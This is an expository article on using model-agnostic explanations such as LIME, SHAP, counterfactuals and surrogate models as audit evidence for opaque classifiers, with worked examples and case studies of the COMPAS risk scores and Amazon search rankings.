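# Model-agnostic explanations as assurance evidence for opaque classifiers

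## Opaque classifiers, assurance cases and explanations made from queries

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case it receives to a class. For example, it may label a loan application "approve" or "refuse", or a scan "tumour" or "clear". Machine-learning classifiers get their rule from past examples instead of from a programmer, and many compute a numerical score and then compare it with a threshold. An opaque classifier is one whose parameters and code the person judging it cannot inspect. The owner may keep them secret, or there may be too many parameters for anyone to learn anything by reading them. The provider is the organisation that owns or runs the classifier, and an auditor is anyone outside that organisation who gathers evidence about the classifier.

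A model-agnostic explanation is an account of a classifier's behaviour computed only from its inputs and outputs. The auditor alters an input, such as an applicant's income, records what happens to the output, repeats this many times and summarises the results. The summary might rank the applicant's details by influence, or give the smallest rise in income that would have turned a refusal into an approval. These methods don't require access to the model's internals, so they work on both secret models and neural networks too large to read. This makes them an obvious source of evidence when a hospital, a regulator or a court has to decide whether a classifier is fit for use. The quality of that evidence depends heavily on which queries the auditor was able to make.

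### Kinds of access

Some auditors have only a record of past cases and the decision on each. This is normal under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023 and requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the city's rules have auditors work from historical data and permit other test cases only when there are too few records for a statistically significant result. An auditor can use such records to compare how often men and women got an interview, but may not be able to tell whether a particular woman would have got one had she applied under a man's name, because the file may not contain a matching application under a man's name.

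Query access, the ability to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs, fills that gap. A label query returns only the decision, while a score query also returns the number behind it. Suppose a classifier refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and approves the same applicant at £46,000. Score queries show the score rising with each extra £1,000, whereas label queries show only "refuse" until the decision changes to "approve". If the decision changes only once, an auditor can still locate the change to within £1,000 with four label queries, by repeatedly halving the interval. Halving is much less effective when twenty features vary at once.

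Many customers and some auditors receive explanations that the provider has computed. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these explanations need not come from the model that made the decision. The most open arrangement gives access to all of the model's internals: the parameters, the activity inside the network, and the gradients, which measure how fast the score changes with each input.

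Writers on auditing usually sort these arrangements into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define the categories differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "grey-box" for limited access to a system's inner workings, such as the activations of some neurons. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical grey-box investigator as a company that deploys another company's model and has the logs, prompts and configuration but not the weights. An audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" could therefore mean either. Casper and colleagues add a further category, "outside-the-box" access, for documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, avoid these labels by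 ranking access in levels. The lowest level is the bare prediction, the next is the raw score, and the network's hidden layers follow one at a time from the output inward. They count the number of queries as a separate resource, which is sensible, since a thousand label queries and ten score queries are hard to compare on a single scale.

Cen and Alur argue that query access is the least an auditor should have. Many different models can result from the same training data, description of the training procedure or bare architecture, so none of these determines how the deployed model behaves. They liken query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to examine every component as well. Casper and colleagues argue that query access is too little, because queries can reveal failures but no finite number of them can guarantee that none remain without further assumptions.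 The two positions are closer than the title of the second paper suggests, because Cen and Alur concede that query access leaves blind spots, including the developer's intentions. They disagree about whether the answers an auditor gets are typical. Cen and Alur hold that the results of a query audit are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, while Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. For a secret commercial classifier, then, it is an assumption in need of defence that the provider answered the auditor as it answers everyone else.

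### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety engineers usually record assumptions of that sort in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that British regulation makes safety cases mandatory for nuclear energy. They set out their own case in a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. An argument connects the top claim to narrower sub-claims, which split further until evidence can support each one directly. An assumption that needs its own justification becomes a side-claim. In their template for autonomous vehicles, the top claim is that the system is "acceptably safe". That is too vague to test, so the next step replaces it with the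 claim that the system meets all its safety requirements, and a side-claim must justify treating the two as equivalent.

Suppose a clinic wants to use a bought-in classifier to pick out blurred X-rays that need retaking. The top claim of its assurance case is that the classifier is fit for that job. The argument divides this into two claims: that the classifier gets fewer than one image in a hundred wrong, and that it responds to blur and not to the logo that each X-ray machine prints in the corner. The evidence for the error rate is a set of 300 of the clinic's own images, labelled by a radiographer, on which the classifier made no mistakes. (If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would get all 300 right only about one time in twenty.) The evidence about the logo comes from queries in which staff covered the corner of each image, resubmitted it and got the same decision. Several side-claims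 remain: that the 300 images resemble those the clinic will send next year, that the provider will not swap the model in the meantime, and that a black rectangle in the corner does not itself affect the classifier's decisions.

The logo test is a crude model-agnostic explanation. The methods below are more elaborate versions of it. Each creates artificial inputs, so it needs a side-claim like the last one.

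### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain a classifier's score $f(x)$ on a single input $x$, LIME fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier near $x$. The auditor first describes $x$ in parts a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or the patches of a photograph, with a 1 for each part that is present. The procedure then runs as follows.

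1. Switch off a random selection of the parts, which gives a new list $z'$ of ones and zeros. Turn the list back into a real input $z$ (an email with words missing, a photograph with some patches greyed out) and query the classifier for $f(z)$. Repeat this $N$ times.
2. Give each invented input a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls.
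3. Fit a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the weighted answers, allowing no more than $K$ of its coefficients to differ from zero.

In symbols, the explanation is the solution of

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that rules out models with more than $K$ features. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then set their weights by least squares. For rows in a table, where there are no parts to switch off, Yadav and colleagues describe a version that draws points around the row, weights them in the same way, runs the lasso and reports the $K$ largest coefficients.

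The coefficients form a feature attribution, a set of scores that divides a prediction among the input features. In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism group.

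Each explanation takes $N$ queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used $N = 5{,}000$, which took under three seconds on a laptop with a model they held themselves. For an auditor who pays per query or faces a daily limit, that many queries could use up the whole budget on one applicant. LIME also describes each input only by which of its parts are present, which limits what it can find. If a classifier calls every sepia photograph "retro", no list of present and absent patches will reveal that. The auditor must also assume that the classifier treats half-greyed photographs and emails with missing words much as it treats whole ones. Yadav and colleagues mention another problem when queries return only labels: if every invented neighbour gets the same label as the original, the surrogate has nothing to fit and the explanation is empty.

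### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's distance, width and number of features are matters of judgment, and different choices give different attributions. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, leave less room for choice. The features are the players and the score is the payoff. Start from a baseline in which no feature is known, reveal the features one at a time, and note how much the score moves when feature $i$ appears. The movement depends on which features came before, so the rule averages over every order:

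$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions with three properties. The first, which they call local accuracy, is that the attributions and the baseline sum exactly to the classifier's score. The second is that a feature missing from the input receives zero. The third is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

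The theorem takes $v(S)$ as given, but an auditor will find it hard to obtain because most classifiers cannot score an application with the age left blank. The usual remedy is to fill each gap with values from other people's records and average the scores. This treats the features as independent, so one applicant's income is combined with a stranger's age and another stranger's job. Filling each gap with the feature's average value needs less computation, but it is exact only if the features are independent and the model is linear.

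There is also the number of combinations. With $M$ features there are $2^M$ groups, more than a million for twenty features. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic method, queries a sample of the groups and recovers the attributions by a weighted linear regression like the one in LIME. The weights are no longer a matter of taste. A group $S$ receives

$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

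With four features, a group of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a group of two gets 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty and full groups, which forces the regression to match the baseline and the actual score exactly.

### Counterfactual search

A person refused a loan may have little use for a column of attributions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such people a changed version of their own application that would have received a different decision: the bank refused you on an income of £30,000 and would have lent to you on £45,000. A changed input of this kind is a counterfactual. To find one, they look for an $x'$ that lies close to the original $x$ and has a score close to a target $y'$:

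$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

The search raises $\lambda$ in steps until the score is close enough to the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, measures how widely the feature varies in the data, so a £1,000 change in income counts for less than a change of 1,000 in a feature that varies less. This distance also favours answers that alter only one or two features, which are easier to put into words. Wachter and colleagues ran the search with Adam, an optimiser that follows gradients. An auditor who can only submit queries has to estimate the gradients from pairs of nearby scores or try one change after another.

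The formula allows impossible values of $x'$. Wachter and colleagues tested it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, with race coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced races of 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Using the distance above removed the impossible grade averages and made the results readable. For example, the network would have predicted an average first-year grade for one black student with an exam score of 28 if the student had been white and had scored 33.5.

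That last result is evidence that the network used race. But as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because the search returns only one of the small changes that would alter the outcome. In their experiment, the counterfactuals for white students never changed race, even though the network was the same.

### Global surrogates and fidelity

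A surrogate can also imitate the classifier everywhere at once. The auditor collects a large set of inputs, queries the classifier on each, and trains a readable model $h$, often a short decision tree, to reproduce the answers. No true outcomes enter into it, because the classifier's own outputs serve as the labels. The auditor then compares the tree with the classifier on fresh inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$:

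$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(z_i)=f(z_i)\bigr].$$

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate or other explanation reproduces the classifier's outputs on stated inputs. When the outputs are scores rather than labels, it can be measured by the average squared difference. The choice of inputs matters. If 5 per cent of applicants are over seventy and a surrogate tree disagrees with the classifier on all of them, its fidelity can still be 95 per cent, and an auditor worried about age discrimination would learn nothing from that figure. Sampling evenly from every possible combination of features would give a different figure, based mostly on combinations that no real person has. High fidelity also does not prove that the tree uses the same features as the classifier. Where postcode and ethnicity are strongly correlated, a tree that splits on postcode can closely match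 a classifier that uses ethnicity.

### Partial dependence and permutation importance

Partial dependence describes the average effect of a single feature. The auditor takes $N$ records, sets feature $j$ to the same value $v$ in all of them, leaves everything else as it was, and averages the scores:

$$PD_j(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f\bigl(x_i^{\,j\to v}\bigr).$$

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. If a longer repayment term raises the score by 0.2 for half the applicants and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the curve is flat. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) gives a similar example, in which averaging hides a feature's clear effect on the outcome. Drawing a separate curve for every record, called an individual conditional expectation plot, avoids this problem. Curves that fan out are a sign of an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the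 value of another. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) pairs these plots with a surrogate decision tree. On simulated data, the tree confirmed one interaction built into the data and showed others that the model had learned. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) provides a numerical test, based on the fact that if two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence, once centred on zero, equals the sum of their separate ones.

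Permutation importance asks how much worse the classifier's predictions become when a feature stops carrying information. The auditor shuffles one column of the data among the records, queries the classifier again, and compares the average loss $L$ (the penalty for a wrong prediction) with what it was before:

$$\hat\nu_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\bigl(y_i,f(x_i^{\,\mathrm{perm}\,j})\bigr)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\bigl(y_i,f(x_i)\bigr).$$

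Unlike everything above, this method needs the true outcomes $y_i$. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, 2018) extends it to models that outsiders cannot query, by computing the range of importance that a feature has across every model that predicts well. The range is informative about a secret model only if we assume that model is among those considered.

Setting or shuffling one feature at a time is harmless when the features are independent. When they are dependent, it produces what *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) calls "impossible data". *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of pregnant men.

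### Two scores with the same attributions

Even with perfectly legitimate inputs and exact arithmetic, an attribution can leave out what an auditor most wants to know. Take a lender that looks at two yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant has a steady job ($a$) and whether the applicant already banks with the lender ($b$). It approves anyone who scores 0.6 or more. Two candidate classifiers use the scores

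$$A = 0.2+0.3a+0.1b+0.4ab,\qquad B = 0.2+0.5a+0.3b.$$

| Applicant $(a,b)$ | Score A | Decision | Score B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.2 | refuse | 0.2 | refuse |
| (1,0) | 0.5 | refuse | 0.7 | approve |
| (0,1) | 0.3 | refuse | 0.5 | refuse |
| (1,1) | 1.0 | approve | 1.0 | approve |

For the applicant at (1,1), with (0,0) as the baseline, the two features can be revealed in either order. Under A, the job adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The bank account adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, which averages to 0.3. Under B, the job adds 0.5 and the account 0.3 in either order. Both classifiers therefore have the same attributions, 0.5 for the job and 0.3 for the account, and the same total of 0.8 above the baseline.

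If the bank account is closed, A's score drops to 0.5 and the lender refuses, while B's score drops to 0.7 and the lender still approves. Classifier A requires both a job and an account, whereas B approves anyone with a job, so the account never changes B's decision despite its attribution of 0.3. Someone who has only the attributions cannot tell which classifier is in use, but one more query, at (1,0), would show which it is, even if it returned only the label.

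An auditor who personally computed the Shapley values already has that answer, since the calculation uses all four scores. Averaging removes that answer from the Shapley values, but other summaries of the same four scores keep it. Shapley values for the decision, coded as 0 or 1, are ½ and ½ for A but 1 and 0 for B. A linear surrogate fitted with equal weight on all four applicants again has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3 in both cases, but its fidelity differs because it reproduces B's scores exactly and misses each of A's by 0.1. An attribution reported without its fidelity, or without the queries behind it, is therefore weaker evidence than it could be.

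### What an explanation can be evidence for

People who offer an explanation in support of a classifier may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

One is a claim about behaviour, that the classifier responds to particular features, in a particular direction, on particular inputs. Explanations made from queries give direct evidence about this claim, and more queries can test it, as in the case of the two lenders.

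Another claim is that the behaviour is proper, which no output of the classifier can establish. Ribeiro and colleagues could see without statistics that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, because they knew what a message header is. The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use explanations to support this kind of judgement in medicine, where clinicians can check whether predictions rest on valid clinical factors. The standard comes from clinicians in medicine and from statutes and courts in law. Wachter and colleagues note that even proof that race influenced a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since the influence may be justified.

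The remaining claim concerns how often the classifier errs. Dong and colleagues define the error rate as the probability of misclassifying the next random input in actual use:

$$\lambda=\int I\{x \text{ is misclassified}\}\;\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx.$$

The operational profile $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the distribution of inputs that the system will receive in service, and $I$ equals 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise. Evaluating $I$ requires the correct label. LIME, KernelSHAP, counterfactual search, surrogates and partial dependence never use correct labels and only compare the classifier's outputs with one another. Dong and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that labels every picture "dog". It is perfectly stable, a surrogate that always answers "dog" would have a fidelity of 100 per cent, and every feature would correctly get an attribution of zero. Detecting the fault requires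 a picture whose correct label is known to be something else, such as "cat". Permutation importance does use true outcomes, but it reports the change in the loss, and a feature can have high importance even if the classifier is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

So a claim about error rates needs labelled test data from the setting in which the classifier will work. The newsgroup classifier's 94 per cent accuracy, measured on labelled test data, was a sound figure for messages from that collection, whose headers contained the same giveaway words as the training set, but a poor forecast for messages from anywhere else. The explanation revealed this problem even though it contained no information about accuracy.

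## COMPAS, Amazon and a résumé filter: explaining systems from recorded outputs

An auditor who has only a file of real cases and the classifier's output on each cannot run LIME, KernelSHAP or a counterfactual search on the classifier itself, because these methods require submitting new inputs. Some regulators may be in this position. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, interpret the European Union's AI Act as giving market surveillance authorities the data sets behind a high-risk system, but not normally the ability to try new inputs on it.

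### The COMPAS records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a proprietary American product from Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its questionnaire has 137 items, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

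Much of what outsiders know about COMPAS comes from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the newsroom used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. Reporters kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records to see who was arrested again within two years. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

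Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score. These percentages can be calculated by counting, without an explanation method. To see whether other factors accounted for the gap, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a formula that adds up contributions from several factors and converts the total into a probability. The regression used race, age, sex, previous offences, type of charge and later reoffending to predict which of 6,172 defendants would score above "low".

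The regression is a global surrogate. Its best-known result is that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other factors being equal. That figure applies to the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 on a felony charge with no previous or later offences. His chance of a higher score is about 18 per cent if he is white and 26 per cent if he is black. For the same man with five previous offences, the published coefficients give a chance of 45 per cent if he is white and 57 per cent if he is black, a relative difference of 26 per cent.

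### One model for the scores and one for the outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, made fuller use of the same records. They fitted a surrogate to the risk scores, and then fitted a separate "outcome model" to what the defendants actually did, using the same people and the same features. Both models start from a constant $c$ and add one term for each feature and one for each pair of features:

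$$g(\hat y)=c+\sum_{i}s_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

An auditor can plot each $s_i$ as a curve, such as the contribution of age at every age, and can also plot each $s_{ij}$, the contribution of a pair of features. The function $g$ leaves a score unchanged and converts a probability to log-odds. Because the contributions add up, the auditor can subtract the outcome model's age curve from the surrogate's. A positive difference at 30 means 30-year-olds receive higher risk scores than their later conduct warrants. Confidence intervals around the difference help separate real gaps from noise.

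Tan and colleagues first tried this on two scores whose workings they knew something about. One was a published formula for guessing whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the surrogate recovered these weights and gave every other feature zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The department released 16 features and said that the score used eight of them. The surrogate gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex. This was a demanding check because the unused features did help to predict shootings in the outcome model, so the surrogate could easily have given them weight by mistake.

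On COMPAS, the surrogate and the outcome model had nearly the same curve for the number of previous offences. But the surrogate assigned more risk to black defendants and to women, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes supported. It also predicted low risk at ages 18 and 19, while the outcome model gave the youngest defendants the highest risk. Tan and colleagues caution that only 3 per cent of the sample was between 18 and 20, and that the outcomes may reflect past discrimination against black Americans.

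### Testing for missing features

In the New York and Chicago checks, the auditors had every feature that the score used, but the COMPAS file lacks most of the questionnaire. Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing features. Suppose a score depends on drug use, drug use also predicts reoffending, and the file omits it. The surrogate and the outcome model will then tend to go wrong on the same people, so the sizes of their errors, $|\hat S-S|$ and $|\hat O-O|$, should be positively correlated.

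For COMPAS, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation ran from 0.10 to 0.13. For the two police scores and loan grades from the company Lending Club, the intervals included zero or came very close to it. The surrogate's fidelity to COMPAS was also poor, with a typical error of about two points on a ten-point scale, and neither a linear model nor a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) did better. Adding 3,000 defendants reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, which suggests that the error came from missing features rather than too few defendants.

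The test can detect only missing features that predict the outcome. Suppose COMPAS gave weight to an answer with no bearing on reoffending, the kind of fault an auditor would most want to find. Leaving that answer out would not hurt the outcome model, so the omission would not make the two models' errors rise together. Wrong matches could also produce some of the correlation, since both models will do badly on a defendant whose file contains a stranger's criminal record. Faults in the follow-up data affect only the outcome model, but they still matter for the comparison. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the files built to study reoffending within two years.

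### The dispute over age and race

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) object to fitting any surrogate when so many inputs are missing. If age is correlated with an answer missing from the file, the fitted age curve will absorb that answer's effect. They tried to isolate the effect of age in another way.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three groups of questions. Only the two ages can lower the score. So at any given age, the lowest possible score belongs to someone just arrested for the first time whose other answers are all the least risky. On a plot of raw scores against age, the bottom edge of the points therefore shows the contribution of age alone, regardless of what the answers missing from the data are correlated with. That edge would be a straight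 line if the guide's formula were exact, but it bends. For the general reoffending score, the edge falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

The argument requires at least one such least-risky person at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal history, but not for the 22 questions about work, education and drugs, because they had none of the answers. The company's reply nevertheless helps their case. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the company's representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who called the guide's formula "clearly informal" and said that a discussion of "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond its scope. It is hard to see why they would mention transformations if the model used age without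 transforming it.

The two reconstructions conflict over the youngest defendants. The bottom edge is highest at 18, whereas the surrogate fitted by Tan and colleagues assigns low risk to 18- and 19-year-olds. Both groups worked mainly from the same county's records, so the conflict probably comes from their assumptions. For example, if teenagers tended to give answers that indicated lower risk on the unrecorded questions, a fitted age curve would dip at 18 even though age itself added the most risk there.

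To test whether COMPAS scores depend on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error from 0.572 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for boosted decision trees. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica had wrongly assumed a linear effect of age.

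The regression ProPublica published groups age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it does not assume that age has a linear effect, and that criticism does not apply. A better objection is that the bands are too crude to separate an 18-year-old from a 24-year-old. Since black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger, the race coefficient could still absorb part of the effect of age.

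Adding race lowers the linear model's squared error by about 0.011, which is a less trivial improvement than it looks. Because roughly half the defendants are black, a fall of that size would require a gap of about 0.2 points between black defendants and others with the same recorded details. On the age curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted, 0.2 points corresponds to an age difference of nearly four years for someone in their twenties.

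Rudin and colleagues are right that an accurate surrogate containing race does not prove that COMPAS uses race, but for the same reason, an equally accurate surrogate without race does not prove that COMPAS ignores it. The Broward records can show that black defendants scored higher than white defendants with similar recorded histories, but not whether questions about jobs and schooling account for the difference. Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring logic. If so, the county could have checked directly what two groups of outside researchers had to infer.

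### Amazon's search results

A similar problem arises with systems that anyone can use. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021) describes an audit in which journalists could run any search on Amazon's website but could not change a product's brand or seller and search again. They therefore had only recorded outputs for explaining the ranking in terms of product features.

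The Markup ran 11,342 popular searches on Amazon and kept the 3,492 that returned at least one of Amazon's own brands or exclusive products. Those products filled 5.8 per cent of the places on the page and 19.5 per cent of the top places. To investigate why, The Markup took 1,415 pairs of the first and second unsponsored products from a search and trained a random forest to predict which had come first. The forest used six product features and, as a control, a random number. It was right 73.2 per cent of the time. Removing the own-brand feature lowered its accuracy to 63.5 per cent, while removing any other feature lowered it by no more than 3.3 points. The own-brand feature alone gave an accuracy of 70.7 per cent.

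Rawal and colleagues returned to this data to show how much an explanation can depend on the surrogate. They say that The Markup used SHAP, although The Markup's own account lists only feature removal, single-feature models, and the forest's built-in importance measure. Explaining a surrogate with SHAP is still common practice. For example, *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) fitted boosted trees to the COMPAS records and computed SHAP values for the trees. An auditor who does this relies on the surrogate to approximate the original system and on SHAP to approximate the surrogate.

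For Amazon, Rawal and colleagues fitted five surrogates of similar accuracy. SHAP and LIME put own brand first each time but ordered the other features differently. The surrogates' internal measures of importance, scaled to add up to 1, also differ widely:

| Surrogate | Test accuracy | Own brand | Reviews | Sold by Amazon | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, the original audit's settings | 69% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
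| Random forest, default settings | 69% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 72% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 69% | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Rawal and colleagues conclude that a company could dispute any such audit by choosing another surrogate. That is true of the rankings below first place, but the finding about own brands holds for all five surrogates. The surrogates also differ in credibility. There is good reason to discard the default forest, because it gives almost a quarter of its importance to a number that the journalists generated at random, a flaw that its accuracy would not have revealed.

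An Amazon spokesperson told The Markup that the company does not favour its store brands through search, and described listings marked "featured from our brands" as "merchandising placements". Those listings made up 84 per cent of the cases in which an Amazon product came top. If a separate rule inserts them, the ranking formula itself might ignore brand. Amazon's reply therefore affects claims about how the formula works, but not claims about where Amazon's products appear, because a rival seller loses the top place either way.

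### Rule of Thumb

The alternative that Rawal and colleagues propose, also called Rule of Thumb, asks how much knowing a feature's value helps someone to guess the system's output. It fits one additive model to all the recorded outputs $C(x)$, and requires the model to give a reasonable guess from any subset $J$ of the features:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)+G\Bigr)\quad\text{for every } J.$$

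Here $G$ sets the guess when no feature is known, and $F$ converts the total into a probability if the output is yes or no. Training minimises the average loss $\ell$ over all records and all subsets, where $p$ is the chance of keeping each of the $M$ features:

$$\sum_{J}\sum_{x}p^{|J|}(1-p)^{M-|J|}\;\ell\Bigl[C(x),\,F\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)+G\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Going through all $2^M$ subsets would take too long, so training hides a new random selection of features at each step, a technique called dropout. After training, the importance of feature $j$ for a particular case is $f_j(x_j)$, and explaining another case needs no further calls to the system.

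Using recorded outputs can greatly reduce model calls and computing time. With default settings, SHAP needs about 500 calls per explanation and LIME about 5,000. In one experiment, Rawal and colleagues explained a language model's predictions for 101 appeals in Indian courts, which at those rates would take 50,500 calls with SHAP and 505,000 with LIME. Rule of Thumb instead learned from 401 predictions already on file. On a laptop, its first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation.

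Using recorded outputs also prevents a provider from giving special answers to an auditor's artificial inputs, because there are none. Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments with classifiers that used race or gender to decide on real records, but an irrelevant decoy to decide on the kind of artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME generates. In nine of the ten, SHAP or LIME ranked the true feature first for no more than 5 per cent of cases. Rule of Thumb did so for at least 89 per cent in all ten, though the task was easy for it because each classifier used a single feature on real records. A provider could still mislead the auditor by choosing which records to release. ProPublica avoided that risk by getting its records from the county, and The Markup by collecting its own.

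Rawal and colleagues tested the explanations of the court predictions by comparing them with passages that law students had marked as important to the judgment. The measure is roughly the chance that an explanation assigns more importance to a marked passage than to an unmarked one, with longer passages counting for more.

| Method | Court appeals | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 | 0.72 |
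| SHAP | 0.74 | not run |
| Integrated gradients (needs the model's internals) | 0.65 | not possible |
| LIME | 0.62 | not run |
| Random scores | 0.47 | 0.50 |

GPT-4.1-nano, a commercial language model from OpenAI, had labelled the 1,600 film reviews positive or negative. The cost of calling the model ruled out SHAP and LIME for these reviews.

Rule of Thumb's lead over SHAP is small for a sample of 101 cases. The scores measure how closely an explanation matches what the students marked as important to the court, not how accurately it describes the model. If the language model had relied on a judge's name or the document's layout, a correct explanation would have scored badly. Rawal and colleagues acknowledge that closer agreement need not mean a better explanation. They also dropped every case the model predicted wrongly, where its reasons are most likely to differ from a lawyer's.

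### Predicting an output and causing it

Applied to Amazon, Rule of Thumb ranks own brand first and often ranks "sold by Amazon" second. Rawal and colleagues present the seller ranking as a new sign that Amazon favours products it sells itself, and as harder to contest because it does not depend on a surrogate. But Rule of Thumb is itself a surrogate, an additive model fitted to the system's outputs. It removes the extra step of explaining one model with another, but its results still depend on the shape chosen for each $f_j$ and on how often training hides each feature. The finding about sellers is also not wholly new. Two of the logistic regressions in the first table above also rank "sold by Amazon" second, and The Markup had already reported it as the best single predictor after own brand, with an accuracy of 61.5 per cent.

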